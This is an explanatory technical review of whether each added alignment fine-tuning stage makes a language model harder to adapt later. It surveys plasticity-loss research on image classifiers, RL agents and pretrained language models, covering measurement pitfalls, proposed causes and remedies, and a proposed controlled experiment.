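# Does each added alignment fine-tuning stage make a language model harder to adapt later?

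## What adaptability means and how it is measured

Developers build a large language model in stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Later stages turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, answers in ways people like, works through hard problems and declines harmful requests. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. A saved copy of the weights at any point is called a checkpoint.

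Continual learning is the study of networks that keep training as their tasks change. Researchers in that field have found that a network can get worse at learning new tasks after training on many old ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. A language model's alignment stages are also a series of changing tasks, so each added stage might make the model worse at learning from the next.

Fine-tuning chains have become long enough for this to matter. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 had three steps, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 alternated between supervised training and reinforcement learning over four steps, and by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude went through many rounds. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, also count later updates that adjust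 a released model's style or policy. Several recent recipes, however, train separate specialists from one shared checkpoint and then distil them into a single model, which means fewer successive versions of the same weights. GLM-5 still goes through three rounds of reinforcement learning before distillation.

### The training stages

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Many developers now add a shorter run on better curated text, known as mid-training, to improve the model's knowledge of particular subjects or let it handle longer documents. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but only continues text. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy instead of answering.

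Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts with good responses. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but it usually covers only the response, so the model learns to answer and not to write the user's half of the conversation. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. The updates are smaller than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. A base model that has been through SFT, and usually one or more of the stages below, is called an instruct model.

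Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. The original method trains a separate reward model on these pairs, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Preference tuning mostly changes the model's tone and format, with a smaller improvement in ability.

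In reinforcement learning (RL), the language model produces its own attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question, instead of learning from example answers. A program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The RL stage of Tülu 3 needed only about 10,000 prompts. Lambert puts the RL training of DeepSeek R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and RL's share of the total has risen since.

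Domain adaptation is further training on material from one field, such as law or medicine. It may use raw documents, as pretraining does, or worked questions and answers. A hospital or law firm can start from either the base model or the instruct model, so any difference in plasticity between them matters in practice. Developers may also add alignment rounds later, for example to teach a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of harmful request.

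### Plasticity, forgetting and two other things

From here on, plasticity means how well a model learns a new task within a fixed training budget. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses this definition. The definition needs a fixed budget because a model that now takes ten times the data to reach the same score has lost plasticity, even if it eventually reaches that score.

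Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, give a formal version:

$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \mathcal{L}}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right], \qquad \theta_t^* = \mathcal{O}(\theta_t, \ell)$$

To measure the plasticity of a checkpoint with weights $\theta_t$, one draws a new task with loss function $\ell$ from a range of possible tasks $\mathcal{L}$, runs the optimizer $\mathcal{O}$ for a set number of steps (2,000 in the paper's experiments), and records the final loss. Plasticity is a reference loss $b$ minus the average of these final losses across tasks. Because $b$ cancels when two checkpoints are compared, only the difference between them matters. The definition measures what the network can learn from its current weights, not everything it could represent. A network with billions of parameters may be able to represent a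 function that gradient descent cannot find from those weights.

Researchers disagree about what a trained network should be compared with to measure its adaptability. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say the literature "lacks a unified definition" and propose one that compares the trained network with a randomly initialized one given the same task and optimizer. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, likewise report a "gap to scratch" for their image classifiers. Comparing with a random network suits small networks but is nearly useless for fine-tuning a language model. A random network learns next to nothing from a few thousand instruction examples, so any pretrained checkpoint would easily beat it. The sensible comparison is with an earlier checkpoint in the same chain, usually the base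 model. Most of the difficulties of measurement arise because these two checkpoints differ in what they have already learned as well as in how well they learn.

Forgetting is the loss of something learned earlier. A model has forgotten if learning medicine makes it worse at programming, and it lacks plasticity if it struggles to learn the medicine. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measures both by scoring each fine-tuned model on the task it has just trained on and, separately, on a set of general benchmarks. Only the first score is evidence about plasticity. The paper uses "harder to fine-tune" for a decline in either score, so the phrase needs some care when quoted.

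Losing earlier alignment is a special case of forgetting. For example, a model may stop refusing dangerous requests after someone fine-tunes it on unrelated data. This is a safety problem, but it isn't evidence of low plasticity, because the later training did change the model. The same model could lose its refusals quickly and still be slow to learn a new field. Adapting a model by putting examples of the task in its prompt is different from both because it doesn't change any weights.

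### Three measures and an invented example

The simplest measure of adaptability is a model's score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes each base model on a task and takes its performance on that task as its plasticity. The study varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during pretraining, and found that some base models with worse pretraining loss performed better after fine-tuning. A model's rank before fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank afterwards.

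A second measure is the gain, which is the final score minus the starting score. It counts only what the model learned during the test.

The area under the loss curve takes in the whole run. Testers record the loss $m_k$ at several training steps $t_k$ and add up the area piece by piece, with the standard formula that appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

$$\text{Area} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=2}^{K} (t_k - t_{k-1})\,(m_{k-1} + m_k)$$

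A smaller area under the loss curve means the loss fell sooner or further. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues train a copy of each checkpoint on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language absent from its earlier training, and measure the loss every 95 steps. The area can differ between two models with the same final score if one reached it much faster. The area and the final score can also rank models differently, since one model may learn quickly and level off while another learns slowly and ends with a better score.

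In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes a base checkpoint and a tuned checkpoint on the same medical questions for 1,000 steps and records each checkpoint's share of wrong answers.

| Checkpoint | Errors at the start | Errors at step 500 | Errors at step 1,000 | Gain | Average error over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40 points | 55% |
| Tuned | 50% | 38% | 35% | 15 points | 40.25% |

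The average error in the last column is the area divided by the number of steps. The tuned checkpoint looks much less plastic when measured by gain, because it improved by 15 points while the base checkpoint improved by 40. It has the better final score, with 65% of answers right compared with 60% for the base checkpoint. Its area is also better, but mainly because it started with fewer errors.

Dividing each gain by the errors available to remove does not settle the matter. The base checkpoint removed half of its errors and the tuned one only 30%, but the last errors on a test tend to be the hardest. It is more informative to line the curves up. The base checkpoint reached 50% errors at step 500, which is where the tuned checkpoint began. Over the next 500 steps the base checkpoint removed 10 points of error, whereas the tuned checkpoint removed 12 in its first 500. From the same level,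 the tuned checkpoint learned slightly faster. (This comparison is rough too, because the base run had by then used half its data and perhaps lowered its learning rate.)

The final score is the right measure for someone who wants a good medical model. A smaller gain from a higher starting score is very weak evidence of reduced plasticity. The evidence would be much stronger if a tuned checkpoint started level with the base model or ahead of it, trained under equally good settings, and still finished behind.

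### What can pass for plasticity loss

A checkpoint can seem less adaptable just because it has less room to improve. One that starts at 95% correct can gain at most five percentage points, however well it learns.

A head start from earlier data is a closely related problem. Researchers on transfer learning call the advantage at the first step "jumpstart", and *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists it separately from final performance and the area under the curve. A head start can mislead in both directions. If SFT included medical questions, the tuned checkpoint starts higher and its gain shrinks. If the new task consists of raw web text, the base checkpoint has more relevant practice, and the tuned one may look damaged when it is only less familiar with that kind of text. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose Vietnamese to keep such transfer low, but models still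 did consistently better on it when the language just before the test was English and worse when it was Japanese. These differences often hid the relatively small effect of plasticity loss.

A decline along the chain could also come from the length of training rather than the number of stages, because a checkpoint after five stages has usually trained for longer than a checkpoint after one. Springer and colleagues found that OLMo-1B did worse after instruction tuning when its pretraining had run to 3 trillion tokens than when it had stopped at 2.3 trillion, with no extra stage in between. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw plasticity fall in small models that trained on one unchanging mixture of languages. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes comparisons that ignore earlier training from those that count it. The distinction matters here because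 two checkpoints with equal budgets on the new task may have had very unequal budgets overall.

The learning rate is probably the easiest of these to get wrong. If a team finds a good rate for the base checkpoint and reuses it for the tuned one, the tuned checkpoint may do worse only because it needed a different rate. Research on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by learning a small low-rank update and leaving the original weights unchanged, shows how large such errors can be. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants, many of which reported big improvements over plain LoRA. Of the 64, 46 used a fixed learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tuned the rate for each of nine variants, each variant's best result was within 1–2% of plain LoRA.

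Measured plasticity also depends on the learning rate. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small language models both with fixed learning rates and with a rate tuned for each checkpoint. With tuned rates, longer pretraining eventually made the new task itself harder to learn on only two of the six datasets, so tuning removes only part of the effect.

Searching for the best learning rate separately for each checkpoint doesn't remove the effect of the previous stage's learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a stage because this improves the scores at that point. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with a constant rate. The 8-billion-parameter model trained at a constant rate was 0.8 points behind the best alternative after pretraining but 1.1 points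 ahead after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even though the best SFT rate was searched for each model. These differences are small, but so are many reported effects of fine-tuning stages. If one checkpoint comes from the end of such a decline and another from the middle of a run, an effect of the schedule can be mistaken for an effect of the stage.

### An experiment on the number of stages

To isolate the number of stages, an experimenter would have to keep the data and the total amount of training the same and change only how they are divided. One base model and one pool of fine-tuning data would be enough, in four versions:

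| Version | Data | Division |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The base model as it is |
| B | The whole pool, shuffled | One continuous stage |
| C | The whole pool, shuffled | Four stages, with the optimizer and learning-rate schedule restarted each time |
| D | The whole pool, sorted by kind (general, mathematics, code, safety) | Four stages, restarted as in C |

The difference between A and B measures the effect of fine-tuning itself. The difference between B and C measures the effect of restarting, which could even be favourable, since *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising a decayed learning rate again can restore a network's ability to learn new features. The difference between C and D measures the effect of changing the data at each boundary. If B, C and D all fell equally far below A, the cause would be the amount or content of fine-tuning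 rather than the number of stages. Versions with two and eight stages would show whether any harm grows with the number of stages.

Version D would need to be run with the stages in several orders, since the result might otherwise depend on whether the last stage happened to resemble the test. A version in which each kind of data gradually gives way to the next would also be useful. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), plasticity loss is milder when tasks change gradually. If that holds here, a developer could keep all the stages and make the transitions between them more gradual.

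The test should adapt a copy of each checkpoint to several tasks unlike anything in the pool. Every checkpoint needs a fresh optimizer, its own learning-rate search and the same budget. The experimenter should repeat the runs with different random seeds and publish the full curves. Liu and colleagues come close to this design. They match token budgets, vary the order of stages and adapt every checkpoint to an unseen task on a small fixed budget. But later checkpoints in each chain have had more fine-tuning in total than earlier ones, so their design cannot fully separate the effect of the number of stages from the effect of the amount of training.

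The clean version of the experiment is also easier to run for some stages than for others. Shuffling four kinds of SFT data together is simple, but preference tuning and RL have different loss functions, and both generally need a model that can already follow instructions, as Lambert points out. Mixing them in from the first step would change what the model learns from them, so an experiment on a full alignment chain cannot fully separate the effect of the number of stages from the effect of their kind.

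## Image classifiers trained on thousands of tasks in a row

The best-known evidence for loss of plasticity comes from image classifiers small enough to train on thousands of tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) published the main experiments in *Nature* as *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Their preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), contains some further results.

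### The ImageNet experiment

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers took 1,000 classes with 700 images each and shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, and 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs.

The network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The researchers set its weights to small random values only once, before the first task. At the start of every task, they set the final layer's weights to zero, because its two outputs now stand for new classes, and keep all other weights. The network then trains on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times in batches of 100, for a total of 3,000 updates. The researchers test it on 200 other images of the same two classes. Because the tasks stay equally hard on average and each test covers only the current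 pair, a lasting fall in accuracy means that the network has become worse at learning.

In the preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, so the error rate roughly doubled. A linear model, which has no hidden layers, also scores about 77%, so by the end the hidden layers were adding almost nothing to accuracy.

The linear model's score stays flat in this experiment because resetting its final layer resets the whole model. But linear models seem to keep their ability to learn even without resets. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado, 2024) proved that linear models can keep learning new tasks indefinitely if each task lasts long enough. Under the proof's assumptions, each task has a single best solution, and gradient descent can reach it from wherever the previous task ended.

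Accuracy on the first task is the baseline for a fresh network, since training starts from random weights. With smaller learning rates, accuracy rose above that baseline before falling. With the largest of the three rates shown, the network did best on the first two tasks, and its accuracy eventually dropped below the linear model's. Dohare and colleagues found no learning rate that prevented the decline.

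They made a more direct comparison with fresh networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An 18-layer network began with five classes and received five more at each stage, while continuing to train on the old ones. At every stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was ahead until it had 40 classes, at the eighth stage, and then fell behind. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower. The network may have lost some plasticity before the eighth stage, because it would fall behind only once that loss outweighed the benefit of earlier training.

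A third experiment varied the number and length of tasks while keeping the total at 48 million examples. It used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and created each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. The shuffle changed every 10,000, 100,000 or one million examples. Accuracy fell across tasks in all three cases, even when there were only 48 long tasks instead of 4,800 short ones. To separate the effect of changing tasks from the effect of long training, one would also need a run of 48 million examples with no change of task.

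### Reinforcement learning

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have used to align language models. They changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The robot learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Its performance also collapsed when the friction never changed, after rising for about three million steps. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, so the data change whenever its behaviour does. The collapse involved forgetting as well as failure to learn, since the robot lost a good way of walking and then failed to relearn one.

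A poor optimizer setting made this worse. PPO normally uses Adam, which scales each update using running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. With the standard settings, the average of the squares reacts much more slowly than the average of the gradients, so a sudden large gradient can cause a very large update. Making both averages react at the same speed helped considerably but did not stop the decline.

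*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for an agent that played a series of Atari games in rotation, with 20 million frames on each visit. In most games, the agent learned more slowly on each return and ended with a lower score than on its first visit.

### Four proposed causes

The simplest proposed cause is that some units stop responding. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every example passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. In the shuffled-digit experiment, up to 25% of units had stopped responding after 800 tasks.

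The weights also grow. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.

The third cause is a fall in effective rank, which measures how many directions a layer's outputs use in practice. To calculate it, the researchers feed 2,000 examples through the network and put the layer's outputs in a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per example and one column per unit. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of this matrix give the strength of the outputs in each independent direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

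$$\operatorname{erank}(\Phi) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Suppose a layer has four singular values. If each has a share of 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is exactly 4. If the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.59 and the effective rank is about 1.8, slightly lower than if the layer used only two directions equally. Some papers instead define rank as the number of largest singular values needed to make up 99% of the total. That number is 4 in both examples, so ranks from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

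A low effective rank does not hurt performance on the current task, which may need only a few directions. It becomes a problem if the next task needs directions the network has stopped using.

The fourth proposed cause concerns the curvature of the loss. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) estimated the number of curved directions at the start of each new task. On four image benchmarks, this number tended to fall when plasticity fell.

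Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, worked out why flat directions would slow learning. In a simplified, linearized network, the error on a new task splits into independent components, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ closely related to the curvature. After $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of a component that remains is

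$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^K$$

After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, an error component with eigenvalue 1 has almost disappeared. About 37% of a component with eigenvalue 0.1 remains, as does about 90% of one with eigenvalue 0.01. If earlier tasks have pushed most eigenvalues close to zero, the network cannot remove much of the error in 1,000 steps, although it might with far more.

### Why none of them is a full explanation

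All four signs often appear together, which makes it hard to tell causes from symptoms. Lewandowski and colleagues looked for cases in which they did not. They trained networks on a small set of digits with repeatedly shuffled labels and changed only the type of unit. Networks with tanh units lost effective rank but kept learning. Networks with leaky ReLU units, whose output does not get stuck at zero, still lost plasticity. A penalty that kept the effective rank high did not prevent this loss of plasticity.

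Other results also suggest that high effective rank is not enough to preserve plasticity. Prakash and colleagues also tried a penalty on low effective rank alone, and plasticity still declined on all four of their benchmarks. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, worsened plasticity loss without increasing the number of dead units, enlarging the weights or lowering effective rank.

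Curvature looked like the best single explanation in 2023, but *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt, 2025) found that no single indicator it examined, including the rank of the Hessian (a measure of curvature), reliably predicted loss of trainability. Noise in the gradients also matters, because a network can have useful directions available and still make no progress if its updates mostly follow noise.

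### Remedies

The mildest remedy is L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, much like weight decay. Shrink-and-perturb shrinks all the weights slightly and also adds a little random noise, which can reactivate dead units.

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, replaces only the units that contribute least. It keeps a running score $u$ for every hidden unit:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

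Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights, so a unit scores low if its output or its outgoing weights are close to zero. From time to time the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no immediate effect on the network's output. The new unit also starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is slow. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer about every 200 updates.

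With this method, the ImageNet classifier did better on its 5,000th task than on its first. It reached its best accuracy on that task after ten passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. On CIFAR-100, the method removed the loss.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component in training. Their ImageNet results support this less clearly, because accuracy kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks with L2 regularization, which adds no randomness. On the shuffled digits, L2 regularization reduced the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it. Prakash and colleagues found almost the opposite on the image benchmarks, where L2 regularization failed on the ImageNet tasks and continual backpropagation failed on CIFAR-100. Both groups tuned their methods, so the disagreement suggests that success depends heavily on experimental details. L2 regularization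 combined with the penalty on low effective rank worked on all four of Prakash and colleagues' benchmarks.

Another approach pulls each weight back toward its initial value. This preserves useful properties of the starting point but also limits how far the network can move. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore sort the weights in each layer and compare them with the sorted initial weights. If two weights start at 0.1 and −0.1 and swap values, the ordinary penalty is 0.08 before scaling, but theirs is zero because the layer still contains the same values. Their version had the lowest error on the two harder benchmarks. In a language model, the natural choice would be to pull the weights toward those of the base model, since pulling them toward their original random values would erase what the model learned in pretraining.

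### Predicting plasticity from a checkpoint

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, asked whether one can predict, without further training, how well a checkpoint will learn. They first proved that a high effective rank does not guarantee that a network can learn a new task. In one of their constructions, a network has 100 possible inputs and an effective rank of 98, but all its hidden units output zero for two of the inputs. The new task requires changing the output for only those two, and the network never learns it at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide random network would, with high probability, remove most of the error in a single step.

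The example is artificial, but it shows why an indicator that ignores the new task's labels can fail. Wang and colleagues' alternative, optimization readiness, uses them:

$$\text{readiness} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{L} \times \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + V}$$

The average gradient on the new task is $g$, the current loss is $L$, and $V$ measures how much the gradient varies between batches. The first factor in readiness is large when the gradient is strong relative to the remaining loss, and the second is large when the gradient is consistent between batches. For a smooth loss and a suitably small learning rate, readiness provably sets a minimum for the improvement from one step.

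They then took pairs of checkpoints and checked whether each indicator predicted which checkpoint's loss would fall by a larger proportion over the next 100 steps. Guessing would be right half the time. The regression task in the table is a small numerical prediction problem in which one input bit flips every 1,000 examples.

| Indicator | Slowly changing regression | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
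| Optimization readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of the representation | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

Effective rank was nearly as good as readiness on the digits but much worse on the regression task. The share of active units was worse than guessing on the digits. These networks were tiny, with at most 100 units per layer, and 100 steps is a short horizon. Measuring readiness also requires labelled data from the new task, and a developer with that data could run a short fine-tuning trial instead.

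### How far the comparison with language models holds

An alignment pipeline has a handful of stages, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of tasks these classifiers were trained on. Dohare and colleagues write that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. They expect methods such as continual backpropagation to bring little improvement when a developer pretrains a network and then fine-tunes it. They did not test this, but the early rise in accuracy on ImageNet and the eight good stages on CIFAR-100 support it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, checkpoints taken after some training also learned new tasks better than the randomly initialized network did, and this ability declined only later.

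Alignment stages also have much more in common with each other than the classifiers' tasks did. One pair of ImageNet classes is mostly unrelated to the next, and each shuffle of the digits destroys the previous arrangement of pixels. SFT, preference tuning and RL all train a model to write good responses, often to similar prompts. When Abbas and colleagues rotated through variants of a single Atari game instead of different games, they found clear plasticity loss in only one of three games, Breakout, whose variants gave the player new ways to control the ball. Similarity between tasks seems to help, but it is hard to judge in advance which tasks are similar enough.

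A classifier also starts with random weights, which are small and varied and leave few units dead. Researchers usually attribute plasticity loss to the erosion of these advantages during training. In a base model, pretraining has already replaced the random weights before the first alignment stage. Any plasticity the model has must therefore come from what pretraining built, and an alignment stage could damage that in ways the classifier experiments would not reveal.

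However, having few stages does not guarantee protection if one of them is long enough, particularly in reinforcement learning, since the walking robot failed on a single unchanging task. Larger networks and modern designs can also lose plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues found that making networks wider and deeper only delayed the loss, and Dohare and colleagues saw it with six types of unit and in a residual network with batch normalization. But all of these networks were tiny compared with a language model, and none had been pretrained on broad data. The classifier results therefore show that ordinary training can destroy plasticity, but they give little reason to expect a measurable loss after four or five alignment stages.

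## Language models that become harder to adapt during pretraining

Pretraining is the natural place to look for plasticity loss because it usually lasts far longer than any later stage. Several groups have trained models for a very long time, adapted copies of early and late checkpoints to something new, and compared the results. The late checkpoints sometimes do worse, but the drop in performance is small or appears only after a very large number of tokens. In some experiments, much of the harm is forgetting rather than plasticity loss.

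### A repeating cycle of eight languages

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran a version of the long classifier experiments with language models. They trained GPT-style models on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each 40-billion-token cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and used the area under its loss curve to measure how efficiently it learned.

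They trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters for up to 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens. These sizes exclude the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors and makes up most of a very small model. They reset the optimizer at the start of each language, so out-of-date gradient averages can't explain a decline. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so early and late checkpoints were trained on the same schedule.

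At first, training on the other languages helped with Vietnamese. After the first cycle, the area under the loss curve fell by more than 1.5% in the 314-million-parameter model and by 0.5% in the 53-million one. Eventually the area began to rise in every model, meaning they were learning Vietnamese less efficiently. The rise began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and only after the seventh in the 83-million one.

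These changes are small. In the 12-million and 27-million models, the area was about 2% larger just after Japanese than just after English. The area was about 12% smaller in the 27-million model than in the 5-million model. The decline is clear mainly because the researchers always tested after the same language, Russian, and followed each model for so long.

### When the decline begins

To date the decline more precisely, the researchers ran extra tests around each model's best point. They tested only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree, and averaged each three neighbouring results. They took the lowest point of the smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss, and fitted a power law to the eight onsets:

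$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. The last column of the table applies the law to each model's exact size.

| Parameters | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset from the law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
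| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with one billion parameters, $P^{0.8269}$ is about 27.7 million, so the onset comes after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with seven billion parameters, it comes after about 9 trillion tokens, five times as many, because $7^{0.8269}$ is almost exactly five. Larger models therefore reach the onset later, but not in proportion to their size. A model ten times as large reaches it after only about 6.7 times as many tokens.

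The exponent is reported to four decimal places but is much less certain than that. Its standard error is 0.10, and with only eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. An exponent of 1, which would mean that the onset grows in proportion to model size, is within that range. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, although it was worse at predicting the onset of a model left out of the fit. For one billion parameters, the line gives nearly the same onset as the power law, 372 tasks. For seven billion, it gives 12.6 trillion tokens instead of 9 trillion. Both seven-billion estimates extrapolate to a model 22 times the size of the largest one in the experiment.

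In the law, "onset" is the point at which a model is best at learning Vietnamese. For some time afterwards, the model still learns it better than it did after the first cycle. The 27-million-parameter model reached its best point after 16 tasks, or 80 billion tokens, but did not become worse than it had been after the first cycle until 320 billion tokens.

### A constant mixture, and no reliable internal sign

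To remove the changes of language, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages and gave them the Vietnamese test every 5 billion tokens. All three models eventually got worse at it. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on one language at a time. This comparison is rough because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in this experiment and after 40 billion in the earlier one. Long training is enough to cause the decline, at least in very small models, though abrupt changes of language may speed it up.

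The researchers also looked for an internal property that tracked the decline in three of the models, and found none. Average weight size usually grew, as it does in the image classifiers. But in the 106-million model it shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after the model's learning had begun to get worse. In the 53-million model it grew throughout the first seven cycles, while the model's learning was still improving.

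Units with very low activity built up to more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million-parameter model and nearly 80% of one layer in the 106-million-parameter model. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three, yet it showed no increase in these units after the fifth cycle.

The third measure concerned attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in the text. A head can become nearly useless by spreading its attention evenly over all the tokens, or it can become stuck on a few of them. The share of stuck heads rose in the 53-million-parameter model and fell in the 106-million one. The share of evenly spread heads rose before the onset in the 106-million model but after it in the 12-million one. The researchers did not measure effective rank or curvature, either of which might have worked better. For now, the only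 dependable way to test how well a language model can still learn is to train a copy on something new.

### Catastrophic overtraining

The Vietnamese test uses the same kind of training as pretraining. Springer and colleagues tested how longer pretraining affects instruction tuning, which is closer to alignment. They call it "catastrophic overtraining" when extra pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning.

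The researchers took six public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, saved at points between 0.04 trillion and 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. They fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions with preferred responses. For every checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a larger model judges how well responses follow instructions. They averaged the results of three runs.

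Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one. It was also about 2% worse on general benchmarks such as ARC, a set of school science questions, and performed only about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. Only the AlpacaEval score is evidence about plasticity, since forgetting alone could explain the other results.

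The result did not hold for every kind of fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on the image tasks kept improving with pretraining up to 3 trillion tokens, and only general abilities got worse. They also saw no catastrophic overtraining in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both OLMo results agree with their law, which predicts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. This agreement is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because any law that put the larger model's onset beyond 3 trillion tokens would have matched that model's result. The two studies also measure different things, and a small slowdown in learning Vietnamese need not make a model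 worse at following instructions.

### Weights that become more sensitive

Springer and colleagues attribute the OLMo results to what they call progressive sensitivity. As pretraining continues, the same change to the weights does more damage to what the model has already learned.

The public OLMo checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the effect of training on more tokens could not be cleanly separated from the effect of a lower learning rate. The researchers therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. For the 30-million-parameter model, the longest run used more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute, although developers often train small models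 on far more to improve them.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning the model. They scaled the noise in proportion to each layer's initial scale and measured how much worse the model became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining. At first, extra pretraining still helped the noisy model, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and extra pretraining made the noisy model worse. This turning point came earlier with more noise.

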